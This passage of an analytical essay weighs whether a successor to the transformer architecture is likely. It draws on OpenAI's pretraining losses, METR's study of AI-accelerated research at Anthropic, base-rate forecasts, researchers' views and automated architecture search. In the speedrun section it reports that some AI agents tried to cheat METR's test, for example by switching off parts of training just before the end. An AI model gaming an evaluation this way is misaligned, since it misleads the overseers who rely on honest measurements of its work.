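2. In the meantime its researchers continued to find ordinary improvements, and its stock of chips grew.
3. Around March 2026 it finished a model with the code name Spud, which co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
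4. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could use the extra chips in a few quick increases in scale. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months.

During 2025, OpenAI's chip supply grew enough that a very large training run would have taken up a much smaller share of it. Epoch AI's Josh You told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of the year. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. By the end of the year, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the same number of chips would have been about a seventh of the total.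 Companies also had less reason to attempt a huge pretraining run because they had found cheaper ways to improve their models, mainly reasoning training.

gw doesn't claim to know that this account is true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. If it is right, OpenAI released an overhang of just the kind that forecasters expect a new architecture to release, and did so by making the existing kind of model work at a larger scale.

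Data could also explain part of the fall. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that data drives progress in pretraining. OpenAI's test is particularly sensitive to data because it consists of code. A model trained on more or better code will predict code better, even if its architecture and compute are unchanged. Pachocki similarly warns that, given what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their loss on code is a poor measure of their general ability. Measuring the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would help to distinguish broad improvement from a change in the mix of training text. If code data were the main cause, the loss on prose should have fallen much less.

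Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the test contains little text. OpenAI's switch to a different tokenizer with GPT-4o could also distort the curve, because loss is an average per token. If GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 on a text of 1,000 tokens, and the new tokenizer split the same text into 950, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 0.96. Without a correction, this would hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the plateau look flatter, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026, two years after the switch.

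A result from Microsoft also makes it less likely that the fall in loss is an artifact. The company tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. So OpenAI's models are not the only ones with low losses, although any fault in the test text would affect both companies' results. The fall is probably real, but its exact slope is much less certain.

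### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal records from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made roughly two years' progress at its earlier rate in one year. By the measure used for other technologies, that is a jump of about 0.9 years. Unlike a one-time gain from a new architecture, this gain keeps growing as long as the faster rate lasts.

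METR's staff combined this result with other evidence and judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier figure without the newest ones was about 1.7, and that someone who looks only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single step up and no lasting acceleration.

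METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause progress to speed up, though compute could still have contributed to progress at its usual rate. METR thinks most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80%. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

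Staff also report large gains, but their estimates are hard to use as evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress only doubled, so either the employees overestimated the effect or the work that AI speeds up is not what usually limits research.

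The public can't check most of this. Before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company did not want to reveal exactly what was driving the speedup, because the information is commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Evidence of an architectural improvement would be an obvious thing to remove for those reasons. The published findings neither suggest such an improvement nor rule one out.

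In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart and found that the same scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with a rate of improvement 1.63 times the old one. On this reading, part of the apparent acceleration is a single gain from model size.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a stronger objection. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, progress at the frontier became about twice as fast, but almost all of that acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Each company had one doubling, at a different time, so the frontier did not speed up fourfold, and Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have plausibly caused OpenAI's acceleration.

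This explanation fits one of METR's caveats, that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later catching up look like an acceleration. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist did not, including records of reinforcement learning, and still considered AI assistance the larger cause by October. The two explanations could both be partly right, with reinforcement learning more important at the start and AI assistance more important later, and neither requires a new architecture.

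### Algorithmic progress with less compute than expected

In the same December 2026 article, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the best available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it to find and test better methods.

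This is first-hand evidence that large gains can come from using compute better. But "algorithmic progress" covers reinforcement learning, data selection and optimizers as well as architecture, and Anthropic doesn't publish its designs. The comparison between the three Claude Sonnet models narrows the possibilities in one case, because their pretraining loss hardly moved while their scores rose by 10 points. An architecture that learned much more from the same text should have lowered that loss, so the improvement must have come mostly from later training.

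### Whether a static design stores up potential

According to the overhang argument, chips, data and skills have accumulated since 2017 while the architecture has stayed the same. The recent accelerations show that the transformer could use much of this stock too. Reasoning training drew on an ability that GPT-4 already had. If gw is right, OpenAI's fall in loss drew on chips and research that had accumulated during a pause in pretraining. The time since the last change of architecture is therefore a poor measure of how much potential remains unused.

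These gains also raise the standard for a successor to the transformer, which would have to compete with models already improved by reinforcement learning. Laboratories could apply reinforcement learning to the new architecture too, so it would not have to make up the whole difference. Faster ordinary progress would reduce its lead in years. If AI assistance doubled the pace, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, a 100-fold gain would equal 2.1 years of progress instead of 4.2.

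In another respect, the evidence supports those who expect jumps. OpenAI's loss went from nearly flat to falling steeply within months, and important mathematical results followed, though no one had predicted the loss at which they would appear. Laboratories can evidently turn resources they already have into capability quickly once they remove an obstacle. In 2024 the obstacle was the lack of a training method, and in 2026 it may have been the inability to run pretraining reliably at a larger scale.

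A new architecture could cause the next jump, and it might help with tasks that reinforcement learning has improved little, such as those whose results no program can check. But a forecaster who expects a jump because current methods don't make full use of the available chips and data has no particular reason to expect it to come from architecture. The recent rapid gains whose causes are best understood came from changes in training.

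## How likely a successor is and how it might be found

The transformer keeps improving through better training, so laboratories have no urgent need to replace it. A successor is still possible, and many people are now looking for one. Their chances are hard to estimate because a new design rarely takes over a whole field.

### Alexander's estimate from the transformer's age

The simplest base rate depends only on the transformer's age. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance, with a 25% chance that it comes within three years.

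The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the period between one major advance and the next. Let t₀ be the time since the last advance and T the remaining wait. The part of the period that has already passed, t₀/(t₀ + T), is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t whenever that fraction is smaller than t₀/(t₀ + t), which gives

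P(T > t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With t₀ = 9, the probability of still waiting falls to 75% after 3 years and to 50% after 9.

| Years from now | Chance of an equally important advance by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |

Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for an advance of that size the same rule gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five years.

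The three-year figure doesn't depend much on the exact form of the rule. If such advances arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%. If the average were 20 years, the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, the chance would be 14%.

The choice of what counts as a comparable advance matters more. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes training on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If reasoning models are as important as the transformer, t₀ is two years, and the chance of another such advance within three years is 60%. This is a reasonable way to count, since Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in compute. But neither discovery was an architecture, so a forecast about architectures should count from 2017. Even then, 2017 is the right start date only if hybrids don't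 count as a successor and no closed laboratory has secretly found one.

The rule would have done poorly in the transformer's early years. In 2018 it would have given an 89% chance of a comparable architecture by 2026, and in 2020 a 67% chance, but none appeared. Because the two forecasts cover overlapping years, these misses are only weak evidence against the rule, but they show how much it relies on a short history when an invention is new.

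Alexander considers the objection that later discoveries are harder because researchers find the easy ones first. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will soon have AI systems doing research too, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

One way to account for this growth is to apply the rule to research effort instead of years. The chance of an advance within a given period is then the effort expected in that period, divided by all the effort from 2017 to the end of it. If effort grows by 10% a year, the chance within three years rises from 25% to 36%. If it grows by 25% a year, the chance is 52%. Both figures assume that research effort stays as productive as it has been. They also count everyone in the field, most of whom, as Llion Jones complains, are improving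 transformers rather than looking for alternatives.

These variations put the chance of a new leading design within three years between about 15% and 50%. The rule covers only when a design is invented, and a new one would probably take at least another year to reach a leading model. The rule also can't predict how large the gain would be.

### Who expects a new architecture

In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, and suggested using AI to look for it. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a sign that insiders were losing faith in scaling. Marcus has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI.

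Altman's words don't imply that much, since a better design can exist while the current one is still improving. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports a later talk at Stanford, in which Altman called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". He conceded that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgment.

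OpenAI has since spent money on the bet, which came with no date or candidate design. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Noam Shazeer left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Google had brought Shazeer back two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks computers are now so large that another hundredfold increase would not transform everything, so researchers have to go back to trying new ideas.

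Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalize far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without a grader scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain that, because our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, since those skills are so recent. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, and claims to have ideas about what it is but declines to discuss them. Sutskever is describing a learning principle, which may or may not require a different network.

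Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in November 2025. The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Brown University (2026) describes a talk in which he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS".

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, a system that predicts what will happen after an action and can therefore compare plans before acting. His method, JEPA, compresses its input into a vector and predicts the vector of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next token itself and a video model might predict every pixel of the next frame. JEPA can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These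 researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before. But JEPA changes what a network learns to predict and doesn't require a new architecture, and V-JEPA 2 is itself made of vision transformers.

Jerry Tworek makes the most direct case for a new architecture. He led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company wants architectures that scale better than transformers and plans to automate much of its own research. In August it was trying to raise up to $500 million, according to Axios (2026).

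机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with both founders, explains their reasons. In 2024 Tworek expected large-scale reinforcement learning to produce human-level AI by 2025. Test scores rose as planned, but the models still struggled with vague or changing problems outside the laboratory. Tworek blames this on models no longer learning after release. Text in a model's context window disappears after a while, and further training on new data is expensive and can erase old skills. He therefore wants to build learning into the architecture, so that a model can keep changing as people use it.

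Anil adds a second problem, the transformer's fixed number of layers, and sees long written reasoning as a workaround for this lack of depth. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer completely. Anil also thinks a design that runs badly on real chips has no practical value, which rules out many unusual designs.

Other new companies have similar aims. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build models that learn from far less data, and The Decoder reports that the company may give up gradient descent, the basis of nearly all current training. Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery" and now runs Adaption Labs, told Fortune (2026) that laboratories are "seeing saturation in the architecture".

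By contrast, Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2026 that the company saw no wall ahead. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 supports Amodei's view, and it came after Sutskever and LeCun had made their main arguments.

| | What is missing | Proposed change | Type of change |
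|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | a gain as large as the last one | none specified | architecture |
| Sutskever | learning well from little data | an undisclosed learning principle | probably training |
| LeCun | predicting the results of actions | predicting compressed states instead of raw data | mostly training, with added modules |
| Tworek and Anil | learning after release, and more depth | a network that contains its own way of learning | both |
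| Flapping Airplanes | learning well from little data | new objectives, perhaps no gradient descent | training |
| Amodei | nothing essential | more scaling and reinforcement learning | neither |

All of these people have an interest in being believed. Founders of new laboratories need investors to think that the transformer is not enough, while Altman and Amodei run companies that have committed enormous sums to the current approach. Altman's bet is largely compatible with OpenAI's spending, because a more efficient design would make its data centers more valuable. Their opinions are therefore weak evidence about whether a successor exists. The funding is better evidence that people will search seriously for one, but much of it will pay for new training methods, which could succeed without replacing the transformer.

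### ASI-Arch and automated search

Automated search for architectures is older than the transformer, but earlier programs could only choose among parts that engineers had listed in advance. Language models can write new code, which makes the range of possible designs much wider. The best-known example is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used to improve linear attention. Their starting point was DeltaNet, the recurrent layer from which Gated DeltaNet developed. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, two models from early 2025, did most of the work in this loop:

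1. The program picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, along with four other good designs as examples.
2. A language model proposes a change to the parent and writes the code. It can consult notes on about 100 papers and lessons from earlier experiments.
3. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat an old idea or let the network look at future tokens.
4. The program trains a small version. A debugging agent repairs crashes, and a monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet.
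5. The design gets a score, which is the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks and a grade from a language model for qualities such as novelty and simplicity.
6. Another language model compares the result with those of related designs and writes down what seems to have helped.

The researchers then tested the better designs at larger sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
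|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 beat the existing designs |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | best gained 0.97 points |

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At the rate Manifest AI paid to convert Brumby-14B, that would cost around $40,000, which even a small laboratory could afford.

The 0.97 points are the best design's lead over DeltaNet in average accuracy on 14 tests (52.01% against 51.04%). Mamba-2 led DeltaNet by 0.34 points, so Xu and colleagues describe their gain as nearly three times as large. But both differences are small relative to the noise in such tests. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba chose for its Qwen models, scored 0.58 points below the plain DeltaNet, and four fifths of that deficit comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions. Some of the best design's lead is also luck,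 because it is the top scorer of five finalists. The five gained 0.56 points on average, and the winner's lead was only 0.25 points on the six tests that the search had not used.

The finalists also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. Every design trained on the same number of tokens, so with equal computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and might have closed part of the gap.

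Xu and colleagues emphasize that the number of successful designs grew steadily with the number of experiments. The designs may not have improved at the same rate, because any design that beat a fixed set of older ones counted as a success. A hundred slight variations on one good idea would all count. An automatic classification attributed only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs to the model's own invention. The others came from published papers or earlier experiments, and the best designs mostly combined familiar gates and convolutions.

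The project's largest runs took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations each, roughly 85,000 times fewer than a leading model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The search also had no way to recognize a scale-dependent gain early. The hypothetical design with a 20% larger exponent would have been only about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival in the first round of tests. It would probably have passed that round, along with the 1,349 designs that did. To find it, a search would have to train each candidate at several sizes and rank the candidates by how quickly their advantage grows with size.

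A newer project fixes some of these weaknesses. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and shared its results but also kept private notes. The agents took turns proposing designs, and a formula gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked recently while reserving some for agents that had had few.

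After 80 rounds of search with models of 150 million parameters, the team had found Context-First DeltaNet. It adds a separate running vector to the table that a recurrent layer uses as memory. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2, a strong 2026 design, in language modeling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. Each design in this comparison had equal training compute, so slower designs trained on fewer tokens. When the researchers removed the profiles, the search stopped improving early.

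GPT-6 Astra needed far fewer attempts than ASI-Arch's 1,773, although each attempt was much larger. But the agents could change only the recurrent layer, not the depth, width or feed-forward layers. Both projects show that AI can refine a known family of designs with modest resources. The transformer instead came from removing recurrence, the part that other researchers were refining.

### AI agents and people in the NanoGPT speedrun

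The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison with human researchers. It is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter transformer to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a further 1.6. The inventions can still matter well beyond the contest. Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for most of its parameters, came from the third record.

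An AI agent and a person share credit for four of the 77 records. The four include a faster way to compute the error and the discovery that the software had ignored one of its settings for months. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but noted that four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

In July METR (2026) tested agents working alone and compared their costs with those of people. Two leading contributors said that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

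The agents started from a record set in March and could each spend more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, and the horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

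These results are dated, because METR did not test GPT-6 Astra or any other model from the second half of 2026. The test also excludes people working with AI, which is how laboratories mostly use AI. Outside this test, Dubach reports that an agent set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy found about 20 changes that together cut a small model's training time by 11%. Dubach also reports that Google's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

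Gains of this size are useful but very different from a new architecture. Making training 100 times as efficient would take 463 separate improvements of 1%. Encouragingly, METR found that the average speedrun record still gives roughly as large a speedup as before, for a similar number of hours, so the easy ideas have not run out at this small scale.

### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to do much more than this soon. In the November 2026 post that published OpenAI's pretraining losses, he wrote that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" was conceivable as soon as 2027. Pretraining advances include better data and optimizers as well as new architectures, so the forecast could come true without a successor to the transformer.

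Pachocki draws an analogy with mathematics, where solutions to open problems arrived one after another once OpenAI had a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76. He considers an equally sudden change plausible in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple insights for years. For example, the advice from Kaplan's team on dividing compute between parameters and data went uncorrected for two years, and every design choice in ConvNeXt had been available before somebody combined them.

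Pachocki concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but someone has to train a new architecture to find out whether it works. In METR's speedrun test, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, even though each took under two minutes. For the largest models, METR notes, a team may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a pretraining idea works. Agents that think faster would still have to wait for those results.

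Finding a good architecture can take little compute, even if proving its value takes a lot. Sutskever points out that AlexNet needed two graphics processors and that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he compares to about two of today's. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer became standard only after others had confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

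A large laboratory also has enough compute for many experiments. A tenth of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run about 590 tests of 10²² operations every day, or six of 10²⁴. A single run of 10²⁶ would occupy them for 17 days. Agents would therefore have enough compute to test thousands of ideas at small and medium scale, but compute would limit how many they could test at full scale. That limit would matter less if agents were better at choosing which ideas to test.

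A sudden run of architectural improvements in 2027 is most plausible if their benefits are visible in small models. Automated search would help less with designs that show their advantages only at large scale or need new chips. Pachocki also doubts that alignment research will advance fast enough for laboratories to use the full speedup safely, and wants them to agree on limits in advance. If they do, they might delay using some new designs even after those designs have been found.
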